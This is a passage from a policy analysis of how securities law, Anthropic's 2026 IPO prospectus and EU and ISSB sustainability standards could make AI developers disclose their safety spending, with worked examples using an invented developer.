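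The two penalties are tiny compared with the costs of a large AI developer. The Nate case is more serious because the company's founder had raised over $42 million from investors and faced criminal charges. Nate was also a private company, so these cases can be relevant to a developer before it lists its shares.

In each case, the SEC could compare a claim with what people or software did. It could just as easily test a developer's claim that it had paid for a safety laboratory that didn't exist. Inflating the safety share of post-training is much harder to prosecute, because the company could produce a memo defending its 50 percent share and the SEC couldn't use any accounting standard to prove the memo wrong. If the company had published its definition of safety spending, SEC staff could test the number against that definition.

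### Proposals to require less

These liability rules remain, but the SEC is trying to reduce how much companies must disclose. In January 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K, arguing that it leads companies to disclose much that is immaterial. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes his aim as making financial materiality the only standard. Under that standard, companies would not have to disclose a safety figure that mattered to the public but not to the share price.

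The items that bear most directly on safety spending had not changed by late November 2026. The SEC proposed an overhaul of executive pay disclosure on November 13, and Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that reform of the business, risk and governance requirements is still to follow. Under the pay proposal, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), companies would still explain the material elements of pay and how they set the amounts, but usually for only two executives. This matters slightly for safety disclosure because companies could still report a safety bonus for the chief executive but might not report one for the head of research.

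In May 2026, the SEC proposed in *Semiannual Reporting* to let companies replace their quarterly reports with one semiannual report on a new Form 10-S. The form would keep the same narrative content but cover six months, as Bell, Ben-Tzur and colleagues explain in *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. If a developer using the form paused training for three weeks, the cost of the pause would be harder to see because the developer would compare half-years instead of quarters. Comments on the proposal had closed by September, according to National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*.

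The SEC has also proposed, in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), to withdraw rules that it adopted in 2024 and suspended weeks later during litigation. The rules contain an unusually close precedent for a line for safety spending. Companies would have disclosed, in their audited notes, costs and losses from severe weather above certain thresholds. For joint costs, a company would have counted the whole amount if severe weather was a significant contributing factor. Under that approach, all $1 billion of the invented developer's post-training might count as safety spending. That figure would be easy to check but is probably not what readers want to know.

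Under Rule 14a-8, shareholders can put a proposal on the company's ballot, such as a request for a yearly report on safety spending. The votes are usually advisory, but a company may act on a proposal that gets wide support. Shareholders may lose this option, because the SEC proposed in September to rescind the rule and leave the matter to state law and company documents, according to A&O Shearman.

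Another proposal would lighten the rules for companies worth less than $2 billion and for all newly public companies, whatever their size, for at least five years after going public. These companies would not need an outside auditor's report on their internal financial controls, which check the ledger that any safety figure would come from. A&O Shearman expects some final rules in early 2027 but doubts that they will all survive the next change of administration.

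## What an initial public offering changes

A private AI developer can keep its accounts to itself until it first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). It then has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus that investors receive. From then on it must keep reporting. Anthropic went through this process in 2026.

### From a confidential draft to a prospectus

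A company filing Form S-1 must include audited income statements for its last three years, or two if it is small enough to be an "emerging growth company". It must also include recent unaudited results for the current year. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that Anthropic's June 30 figures would have become stale on November 13, so a later listing required figures through September 30.

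Companies usually submit the first draft of their S-1 to the SEC in confidence. SEC staff send comments, which may include requests to clarify an accounting policy or substantiate a claim about the business, and the company revises the draft and replies. This can go on for several rounds. The company must then publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show (the meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors), according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Outsiders can therefore compare the drafts to see what changed during the review.

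The SEC's review doesn't guarantee that the numbers are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. If SEC staff ask a developer to support the statement that it invests heavily in safety, the developer can supply a number or delete the statement.

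### Who pays for a false figure

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect. They don't have to prove intent, which Rule 10b-5 requires, and they usually don't have to prove that they read the prospectus. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake.

Suppose the invented developer from earlier sections sells 100 million shares at $50 each. Its prospectus claims that it spent $1.35 billion on dedicated safety work, but its ledger supports only $430 million. The overstatement becomes public, and the shares are worth $44 when investors sue. They can claim $6 a share, or $600 million in all. If the developer proves that a market-wide slump caused $4 of the fall, it owes $200 million.

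Section 11 also lets investors sue if the company left out a material fact that SEC rules required, even if nothing in the document was misleading. If those rules required the developer to discuss a $300 million increase in its monitoring costs, leaving it out of the prospectus would give investors a claim that they would not have under Rule 10b-5(b). But no SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose total safety spending, so Section 11 alone doesn't force a developer to publish it.

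Directors, the executives who sign the registration statement, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too, but they can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. The auditor is liable under Section 11 only for the part it audited, which excludes a safety figure in the narrative and half-year results that it only reviewed. An auditor would therefore have good reason to demand a definition and records before allowing a safety figure into the audited notes.

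The underwriters' liability gives someone outside the company a reason to check the narrative as well. Underwriters usually ask for a "comfort letter", in which the auditor matches numbers in the prospectus to the accounting records. The auditor could check a safety total built from payroll codes and computing bills, but probably not managers' estimates of how their teams divide their time, because those don't come from records under financial controls. The bankers and lawyers might advise the company to drop a figure based on such estimates.

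The statutory safe harbour for forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering, although courts may still dismiss a claim over a forecast that came with specific warnings. A developer that plans to double its safety budget next year therefore takes more legal risk by putting the plan in its prospectus than in a later annual report.

Section 11 has limits. Investors must sue within three years of the offering, and in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) the Supreme Court confirmed that they must show their shares came from the registered sale. This is easy while only registered shares trade, but gets harder once employees and early backers start selling theirs. The section also doesn't cover ordinary annual reports, unless the company later sells more shares under a registration statement that incorporates them. The strictest liability therefore applies mainly to what the company says at the time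 of the offering.

### What follows the listing

A listed company files an annual report with audited accounts, interim reports without a full audit, and short reports on certain events, such as a change of auditor. Anthropic's prospectus included third-quarter results, so its first periodic report will be the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027.

A newly listed company can leave reports on its internal financial controls out of its first annual report. In the second, management must assess the controls and, at a large company, the auditor must give an opinion on them. Anthropic did not tick the emerging-growth company box on the cover of its filing, so it can't use the longer exemption for such companies. Under present rules, the auditor's first opinion on Anthropic's controls would come in early 2028, in the same report as the company's first table of expenses by natural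 category. An SEC proposal to exempt newly public companies from this requirement for at least five years could delay that opinion.

These controls cover the ledger. If Anthropic had a cost code for safety research and used it in its financial reporting, the auditor's work might cover that code. The auditor's work would not cover a spreadsheet that the research department kept for a blog post.

### Anthropic's offering

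Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, which gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". The public learned about Anthropic's costs in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What outsiders learned about costs |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Confidential draft | Nothing |
| Late September | Reuters reports on a draft it has seen | Computing and total operating expenses for 2025 |
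| October 26 | Public S-1 | Results for the first half of 2026, with a blank table of contractual obligations |
| November 2 | Amendment | Third-quarter results and a completed table |
| November 10 | Amendment with a price range of $70 to $78 | Updated purchase commitments and leases |
| November 18 | Registration takes effect | Final price of $83 |
| November 19 | Trading begins on Nasdaq | |

Anthropic (2026) announced the final price on the day the registration took effect. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). If a false statement in the prospectus caused the shares to fall 10 percent below the offering price, investors who had bought in the offering could claim more than $9 billion under Section 11. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, including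 Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It did not register those shares, so Section 11 doesn't protect the buyers.

The blank table shows how much can change between a draft and a final filing. According to The National Law Review, the table stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing, but its structure changed. The first draft had rows for real estate leases, equipment leases and purchase commitments, while the public version instead separated operating leases from finance leases. The November 2 amendment filled in the amounts, which came to $895.4 billion.

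These categories will affect Anthropic's expense table for 2027. The company leases equipment from Broadcom and buys cloud services from Google and Amazon, so the cost of a safety experiment could appear on different lines depending on which chips it used.

### What the filing shows about computing and research

The filing discloses Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure costs. The 2025 figures below come from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) and The Indian Express. The first-half figures come from Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and the third-quarter costs from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Third-quarter revenue is the nine-month total minus the half-year total. For 2026, total costs are revenue plus the operating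 loss.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $10 billion |
| Total operating costs | $12.65 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Computing as a share of costs | 58% | 53% | 57% |

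Only the 2025 column covers a full audited year. The net losses are far larger ($80.7 billion for the first half of 2026) because Anthropic's rising valuation increased the recorded value of notes that convert into shares. These losses are therefore almost no guide to what the company spent.

According to Tom's Hardware, research and development spending went mostly to computing for training and research, plus internal use of Claude, and grew about fivefold in a year. The site's figures imply that sales and marketing cost roughly $3 billion. Subtracting that and the $2.38 billion cost of revenue from the first-half total leaves between $11 billion and $12 billion for research and head-office costs combined.

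The split between these captions depends on how Anthropic allocates its computing costs. The company says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. An auditor would test that division in the annual accounts because it affects the published captions, but would have no reason to test how research spending is further divided between safety and capability work.

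A shared pool also makes it unclear what an hour of safety computing costs. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than multiyear ones and were a primary driver of its third-quarter loss. Suppose half the hours in a pool cost $2 each under multiyear commitments and half cost $4 under short-term ones. A safety project that uses 10 million hours costs $30 million at the average price. If the company argues that the project ran on capacity it already had under multiyear commitments, the cost is $20 million. If the project forced it to rent more at short-term prices, the cost is $40 million. A share of computing hours, such as Anthropic's 6 percent, avoids this question, but anyone who converts it to dollars has to choose a price.

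The third-quarter figures are better than the first-half ones for converting the safety share into dollars, because the July week that Anthropic sampled falls in that quarter. If research again took about 66 percent of computing, 6 percent of research computing was roughly $400 million. The real amount could be lower, because some of the extra short-term capacity may have gone to customers. An amount of $400 million would be 2.3 percent of total costs and 70 percent of the quarter's operating loss. If an auditor set a threshold of 1 percent of total costs, or about $175 million for the quarter, safety computing alone could well exceed it. That doesn't oblige Anthropic to disclose the amount, but the company could hardly justify leaving it out as too small to matter.

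### Whether Anthropic put a price on safety

Nobody has yet confirmed whether the final prospectus gives an amount for any safety cost. The best available evidence is the September draft, which gave no figure for safety research. In it, Anthropic said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to The Indian Express, and that safety research competes with model development for finite computing, money and skilled researchers.

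The final prospectus may differ from the draft. Anthropic filled in a table covering $895.4 billion after that draft, so it could also have added a safety figure. Press coverage is an unreliable guide to what a filing contains. The Korea Times wrote that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing in the coming year, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives that amount as a plan for a decade and reports that commitments due in the year to September 2027 were $70.7 billion.

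Anyone checking the final prospectus should start with the segment note and management's discussion. A search for "safety" would miss costs that the company calls security, safeguards, trust or evaluations. It would also return commitments that may not be costs yet, such as the $200 million for studying AI's economic effects.

The filing describes at least one safety measure that probably cost Anthropic money. According to The Indian Express, it discloses that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The accounts won't show any revenue lost to the delay, just as they wouldn't for a delayed release.

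The SEC's comment letters may show whether staff asked about any of this. The SEC publishes them no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, or about December 17, 2026, for Anthropic. Until then, analysts can only guess what staff asked by comparing drafts, and The National Law Review cautions that not every change results from an SEC comment. A question about how Anthropic divides its shared computing would be especially useful, because the company's reply might describe records that could also support a figure for safety spending.

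### What outsiders had before

Before the filing, people who wanted to estimate a developer's safety effort had to use proxies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used the share of each company's published research that concerned safety, and found a robust downward trend for Anthropic. However, it notes that the capability side of the company may simply have started publishing more. A paper count also doesn't reflect what each paper cost, since a two-page note and a year-long project each count once.

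Anthropic published its 6 percent figure in September, while SEC staff were still reviewing its draft S-1. Readers had no official figure for the company's computing costs to apply the percentage to. The S-1 later provided most of the missing information, but not the cost of research computing alone, which is the base for the percentage.

Two Chinese developers of language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, came closer to providing that base when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus reported research expense of about 2.2 billion yuan for 2024, around 70 percent of it for computing services. MiniMax reported research expense of about $189 million for the same year and also disclosed the cost of the cloud computing used to train its models. If Zhipu said that 6 percent of its research computing went to safety, a reader could calculate the amount without estimating how much computing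 served customers. But the computing line doesn't separate safety tests from other uses of the same machines.

Hong Kong also has an unusual rule that makes research spending a condition of listing for some companies. Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which covers specialist technology companies, requires research investment to make up at least 15 percent of operating expenditure at a company with established sales, and 30 or 50 percent at one with little revenue. An exchange could in principle set a similar minimum for safety, but a company just below the minimum could reach it by counting a larger share of post-training as safety spending, without spending any more.

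OpenAI remains private, but readers can use its leaked 2025 accounts to compare its total costs with Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Both companies spent between $2.60 and $2.80 for each dollar of revenue that year. Readers can make this comparison because accounting standards define revenue and operating costs. For safety, the companies have published only the share of Anthropic's research computing that goes to it and OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring overhead, which can't be compared because they are measured against different bases.

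The leaked accounts also lack the legal status of filed accounts, and Cape Fear Advisors treats them as "reported, not filed". No investor bought shares under a registration statement that contained them, so nobody could sue under Section 11 over an error. OpenAI also has no duty to publish the next year's accounts for comparison.

### Risks to shareholders and risks to everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing presents harms such as job losses and rogue AI agents only as risks to the company, although about 30 percent of its 240,000 words concern risk. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a Public Risk Statement, about the risks to other people.

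Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, would draw on a 103-entry register of AI harms that he assembled in research with Oxfam. It records who bore the harm and how ready the remedies are. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of workers' skills not at all. The new statement would have to describe what has worked, including who checks an AI system's output and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

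Part of his complaint is about securities law, because a company that follows the SEC's rule on risk factors will describe most harms in terms of how they affect the company. Some of his examples also fit Anthropic poorly. Amnesty International published its report on the Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. An account of harms across the industry may belong in a public register more than in one company's filing.

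The filing also discloses more about harms to others than Chakravorti acknowledges. Anthropic says on the cover that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct" and its stated public benefit. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, Anthropic warned in the draft that misaligned systems could "corrupt institutional decision-making" and that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society. But Anthropic doesn't say in these passages how likely the harms are, who would bear them or what it spends to prevent them, so the core of his objection still holds.

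Anthropic could disclose its safety spending in a statement that Delaware law already requires. As a public benefit corporation, it must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress, and an outside check is required only if the company's charter or bylaws call for one. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results. A safety-spending figure would also describe effort, so he would presumably want it only alongside evidence that the safeguards worked.

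thezvi's criticism concerns Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim a large mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and he reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The filing gives him some support. It says that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express.

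Against his reading, the draft warned that Anthropic's governance could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests and business performance", as The Business Times quotes it. That tells investors they could lose money for the sake of the mission. But a company has a legal reason to include such a warning whether or not it expects to sacrifice profit, and a legal reason not to promise that sacrifice, since investors could sue if the promise proved false. The tone of a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do, and a record of past delays and spending would be better evidence.

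### Candour and pressure after listing

Listing has clearly made Anthropic disclose more about its finances. Within five weeks it published its computing bill, a return to operating losses and nearly $900 billion of commitments. It would have had little reason to volunteer the last two. The effect on its statements about safety is less clear. In its filing, as quoted by Chakravorti, the company told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its lawyers a reason to edit such statements. During the offering it declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times, citing quiet-period rules, which restrict what a company can say outside its prospectus while it sells shares.

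There is good evidence from mining that putting safety information into financial reports can change behaviour. Since 2010, US law has required listed mine owners to include their mines' safety records in their SEC filings, although a government website already published the records. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Including the records reduced safety citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. It also reduced productivity by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the improvement cost the mines something. However, the owners had to report violations and deaths, which are easier to define than an AI developer's safety budget and more directly related to harm.

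Studies of earnings pressure point the other way. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 financial executives, and 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel found that workplace injury rates were higher at companies that just met or beat analysts' forecasts. These findings are closer to the worry about AI developers, because cutting safety spending can raise this quarter's profit while the harm comes later. Both studies cover established companies with profits to protect, so they may apply less well to a company whose investors mainly expect growth.

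Anthropic's shareholders have little power to demand cuts to safety spending. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. The share price still matters because Anthropic pays employees partly in shares and may want to sell more shares. But only eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, and the company delayed its next model to January. This suggests that Anthropic was not rushing to please its new shareholders, though one decision so soon after a record offering is weak evidence.

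The offering relieved the pressure for a while. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and the public and private sales added almost $118 billion before fees. At $400 million a quarter, the new money alone would pay for safety computing for more than 70 years. But Anthropic owes far more on its computing contracts. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 exceeds a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company owes much of that whether or not customers keep buying. If revenue fell short, it couldn't easily cut its contracted computing bill, but it could quickly move chips from safety research to serving paying customers.

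## Sustainability reporting in the EU and under the ISSB standards

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to report on the risks it creates for people outside the company. EU law already requires something similar of large companies. Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), they must include a sustainability statement in their management report, covering how they affect people and the environment and how social and environmental matters affect their finances. They prepare the statement under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), one of which requires a company to disclose any significant amount it spends on dealing with a harm and to show where that amount appears in its accounts.

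### Which companies must report

The CSRD originally covered most listed companies, as well as any company that met two of three criteria: €25 million of assets, €50 million of revenue and 250 employees. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains that it now covers only companies, listed or not, that exceed two much higher thresholds. The change came from the Omnibus I Directive, which took effect on March 18, 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by March 19, 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

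| Type of company | Test | First financial year under the new rules | Report published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU company or group | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of turnover | 2027 | 2028 |
| Non-EU company with securities listed in the EU | The same | 2027 | 2028 |
| Other non-EU parent company | More than €450 million of EU turnover in each of the last two years, and an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million | 2028 | 2029 |

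Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026) is the source for the test for non-EU parents, and HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* is the source for the dates. Some large listed companies have been reporting since the 2024 financial year. EU countries may exempt those below the new thresholds from reporting for 2025 and 2026, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026).

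An independent practitioner must give limited assurance on the statement, a weaker check than a financial audit. The Omnibus dropped the original directive's plan for a later move to reasonable assurance.

Anthropic and OpenAI will probably both have to report as non-EU parents, judging by their size rather than by reported EU revenue. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so it would exceed the €450 million threshold (roughly $500 million) if less than 1 percent of that came from the EU. For OpenAI, the threshold was about 4 percent of its 2025 revenue. Both companies contract with European users through Irish subsidiaries, which could meet the €200 million test.

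Google, Meta and Microsoft are far above the thresholds. Their Irish subsidiaries sell to customers across much of Europe, and any subsidiary with more than 1,000 employees may have to report for 2027, a year before its parent. The subsidiary's report might reveal little about safety spending, because if the parent develops and tests the models in California, the cost of testing may appear in the Irish accounts only as part of a licence fee.

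Mistral, the French developer, is an EU company, so it has to report only if it meets both tests in the first row. By most accounts, it began 2026 with fewer than 1,000 employees. If it stayed below that number, it would be exempt whatever its revenue.

The EU is still writing the standards for non-EU parent companies. EFRAG, the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, published a draft in July 2026. Mondaq's *Revised ESRS And Voluntary Sustainability Reporting Standards Become Final* (2026) reports that EFRAG expects to submit its final advice in January 2027. The directive largely limits these parent-level reports to impacts on people and the environment, so a US developer would have to focus on the harms that its SEC filing covers mainly as risks to the company. If the parent withholds information, the subsidiary must publish what it has and state that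 the parent didn't supply the rest.

### How AI safety could enter a report

Under the CSRD's double materiality test, a company reports on a topic only if it is material in at least one of two ways. A topic is financially material if it creates risks or opportunities that matter to investors and lenders. It is also material if the company has, or could have, a serious impact on people or the environment. To judge a potential impact, the company considers both its likelihood and its severity, which depends on how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect and how hard it would be to put right.

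Suppose a developer's model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. The patients have no contract with the developer, and perhaps none could sue it successfully. Investors might therefore lose little, but the developer would still have to consider the harm to patients.

The topic then needs a place in the report. ESRS S4 covers consumers and end-users, including their privacy, access to reliable information, personal safety and the protection of children. It easily covers a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to harm himself, but not the hospital's patients, because they never used the model. Another standard, ESRS S3, covers affected communities, but it was written mainly with people who live near a mine or factory in mind. EFRAG's *ESRS-40a Exposure Draft* (2026), the draft for non-EU parent companies, contains versions of both standards.

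When no standard fits a material topic, the company must write its own "entity-specific" disclosure. Misuse by outsiders and loss of control over an AI system would probably fall into this category. The spending rule still applies, because EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS 2* (2026), which sets out the general disclosures, applies the requirements on policies, actions, metrics and targets equally to entity-specific topics. But neither S3 nor S4 prescribes any metrics, so a developer would have to choose its own.

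### The rule on actions and resources

ESRS 2 requires a company to describe the key actions it takes to manage a material impact or risk, including their scope, timeframe and expected outcomes. If it has devoted significant financial resources to these actions, or expects to, it must describe the type of resources, disclose the amount for the year along with the relevant line items or notes in the financial statements, and give an indicative range for future spending.

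The rule dates from the first standards in 2023, and it is still there after a later simplification cut the standards' mandatory datapoints by about 60 percent. The table draws on the side-by-side texts in EFRAG's *Comparative Table* (2025).

| Version | When it applies | Current spending | Future spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 standard | An action plan requires significant operating or capital expenditure | The amount, with an explanation of how it relates to the most relevant amounts in the financial statements | The amount |
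| July 2025 draft | Significant resources go to key actions | The amount for the reporting period, with the line items or notes that include it | An indicative range |
| November 2025 advice and July 2026 final text | Significant financial resources go to key actions | The amount of significant financial resources, with the line items or notes | An indicative range |

The Commission adopted EFRAG's November wording on spending unchanged. The new text still uses the words "significant", "amount" and "financial statements", and still refers to operating and capital expenditure. It is better in one respect, because a company must now identify the line items that contain the money instead of explaining a looser relationship to the accounts.

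The guidance around the rule became more lenient. Companies may report resources such as staff time in non-monetary terms, and EFRAG's *Log of Amendments* (2025) explains that this spares them from converting staff numbers into money. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections spends $200 million on safety staff. If that pays for 400 people, the developer could argue that reporting "400 full-time employees" is enough. Anthropic's statement that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects would already be in an acceptable form.

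Companies may also limit the disclosure to actions they have approved and announced. A developer that doubled its spending on misuse classifiers without announcing it could leave out the increase, but would find the cost harder to omit if it had publicized the change in a blog post. The rule therefore helps people test public claims, but it does not reveal unannounced cuts.

Three other deletions matter for safety spending:

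- The 2023 text required a company to disclose any metric it used to evaluate its performance on a material topic. A developer that tracked the safety share of its computing for this purpose would have had to publish it. Under the final text, disclosures "may include" such metrics.
- The 2023 text required a company to state whether an outside body other than the assurance provider had validated a metric. EFRAG considered this redundant because the reports already receive limited assurance. In AI safety, however, an outside evaluator may understand the metric much better than an accountant does.
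- Companies no longer have to report progress on action plans from earlier years. If a developer forecasts spending of $250 million to $350 million and then spends $150 million, it must publish the $150 million, but readers may have to find the old forecast themselves.

A company must disclose the calculation method, significant assumptions and limitations for any metric it reports. If Anthropic reported its 6 percent share of research computing, it would have to explain its policy of counting ties as capability work. The standard doesn't make clear whether an amount spent on a key action is a metric, so a company might publish a dollar figure with less explanation than a percentage.

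ESRS 2 also requires a company to disclose any sustainability target that a director's bonus depends on, and the share of variable pay that depends on it. Disclosure of a bonus tied to safety spending would therefore show that the board had a figure for that spending.

### A disclosure on preventing misuse

The invented developer's two main actions against misuse are its classifiers and its tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose their costs fall under these captions:

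| Key action | Cost of revenue | Sales and marketing | Research and development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | $85 million | $15 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 0 | 0 | $80 million | $80 million |
| Total | $85 million | $15 million | $100 million | $200 million |

The sales and marketing amount is for screening free users. The central part of the disclosure could read:

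> "People could use our models to develop weapons or break into computer networks, and most of those harmed would not be our customers. In 2028 we screened requests for signs of misuse and tested new models for dangerous capabilities. These actions cost $200 million, which we include in cost of revenue, sales and marketing, and research and development. We expect to spend $250 million to $350 million on them in 2029."

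US GAAP and the SEC's rules do not specifically require a statement like this. The statement gives an amount for a stated purpose, which the assurance provider can trace through the ledger to the audited accounts. It also covers spending under three captions, while a breakdown of research expense would not cover all three.

But the developer doesn't have to publish the table. It can combine the two actions into one amount and name the captions without saying how much falls under each. Someone who reads that $200 million lies somewhere within $10 billion of costs can't check the figure. And if the developer cut spending on evaluations by $40 million while its classifiers became $40 million more expensive to run, the total would stay the same.

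The standard requires the developer to disclose resources "allocated" to an action, but it also doesn't explain how to allocate joint costs, such as the cost of one training run that serves two purposes. The developer could reasonably call its $1 billion of post-training a key action against misuse, because it teaches the models to refuse dangerous requests. The developer could leave that cost out, count half of it and report $700 million, or count all of it and report $1.2 billion.

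The neighbouring rule on financial effects handles this better. If a company can't separately identify a risk's effect on its finances, it may omit the amount, but it must then explain why, name the affected line items and, where useful, give a figure for the combined effect. The developer could follow this approach by reporting $200 million for dedicated actions and, on a separate line, $1 billion for post-training that also reduces misuse.

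A developer might want to withhold even the total. The final standards allow companies to omit trade secrets, information whose protection is necessary for security, and information that could seriously harm their commercial position. According to *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS vs EFRAG Technical Advice* (2026), by the Belgian institute of auditors (IBR-IRE), a company must disclose that it has used the exemption for each item it omits and reconsider the omission every year. Details of how a classifier works would probably qualify for the exemption, but a single total of $200 million seems unlikely to help an attacker.

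All this applies directly to companies that report under the full ESRS. A US parent could choose to use those standards, but otherwise its duties will depend on the final standard for non-EU groups.

### What published reports offer so far

Companies have published ESRS reports since 2025, but these offer little precedent for a disclosure like the invented developer's because the first companies to report were mostly large ones listed in the EU. Few of the leading AI developers were among them.

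The German software company SAP is a closer comparison than most because it sells AI features to businesses and used the ESRS for its 2024 report. In its public material on AI, SAP describes an ethics policy and a steering committee that reviews sensitive uses. Such information would address the requirements on policies and governance, but not the one on spending. It is unclear whether any company has given a spending figure for an AI safeguard in an ESRS report.

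Companies' reactions to the 2023 rule suggest that they find such amounts difficult to produce. According to its log, EFRAG replaced the future amount with an indicative range because companies complained that future resources were hard to estimate. It then limited the disclosure to approved and announced actions after further objections in the public consultation. These companies had climate and workforce programmes, whose costs are often easier to separate from other spending than the costs of making a model safer.

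### The EU Taxonomy as a precedent

The EU has already tried to measure spending by purpose. The EU Taxonomy lists economic activities in law and sets technical tests for whether each is environmentally sustainable. Companies covered by the CSRD report the share of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure associated with activities that pass.

An activity on the list is "eligible". It is also "aligned" if it contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives, does no significant harm to the other five and meets minimum social safeguards. Running a data centre is on the list, and the tests cover matters such as energy efficiency and refrigerants. If a developer spends €1 billion on capital projects in a year, including €300 million on a data centre that passes every test, its capital expenditure ratio is 30 percent.

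The Taxonomy avoids many joint-cost problems by classifying whole activities. Once the data centre meets the criteria, the full €300 million counts, so nobody has to divide it between climate and profit. This works because engineers can define an efficient data centre. No comparable test exists for a safe model, and without one the same method would let a developer count its entire training budget as safety spending.

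The operating expenditure ratio can also mislead because of what its denominator omits. The denominator includes uncapitalised research and development, building renovation, short-term leases, maintenance and repairs, but leaves out most other running costs. A company with a ratio of 20 percent may therefore spend a far smaller share of its total operating costs on green activities. Anthropic's 6 percent figure has the same weakness because it is a share of research computing only.

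Companies' ratios have been hard to compare despite detailed legal definitions. To count an activity as aligned, a company needs evidence that it passes every test, and some companies have reported no alignment because they couldn't assemble that evidence. Two companies with equally efficient buildings can therefore report very different ratios. In 2025, the Commission's expert group on sustainable finance recommended cutting the reporting burden by more than a third and singled out the operating expenditure ratio for relief.

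A simplified version took effect in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus update*. Companies no longer have to assess activities that make up less than 10 percent of the relevant turnover, capital expenditure or operating expenditure. This exemption is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but applying it to a safety ratio could eliminate the ratio altogether, because the invented developer's dedicated safety work is 4.3 percent of its total costs.

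### Standards written for investors

Outside the EU, many countries have adopted or are considering the standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a sister body of the IASB. The ISSB's general standard, IFRS S1, requires a company to disclose sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects, meaning its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The company has to disclose harm to other people only if that harm could affect these prospects. The US doesn't require companies to use IFRS S1.

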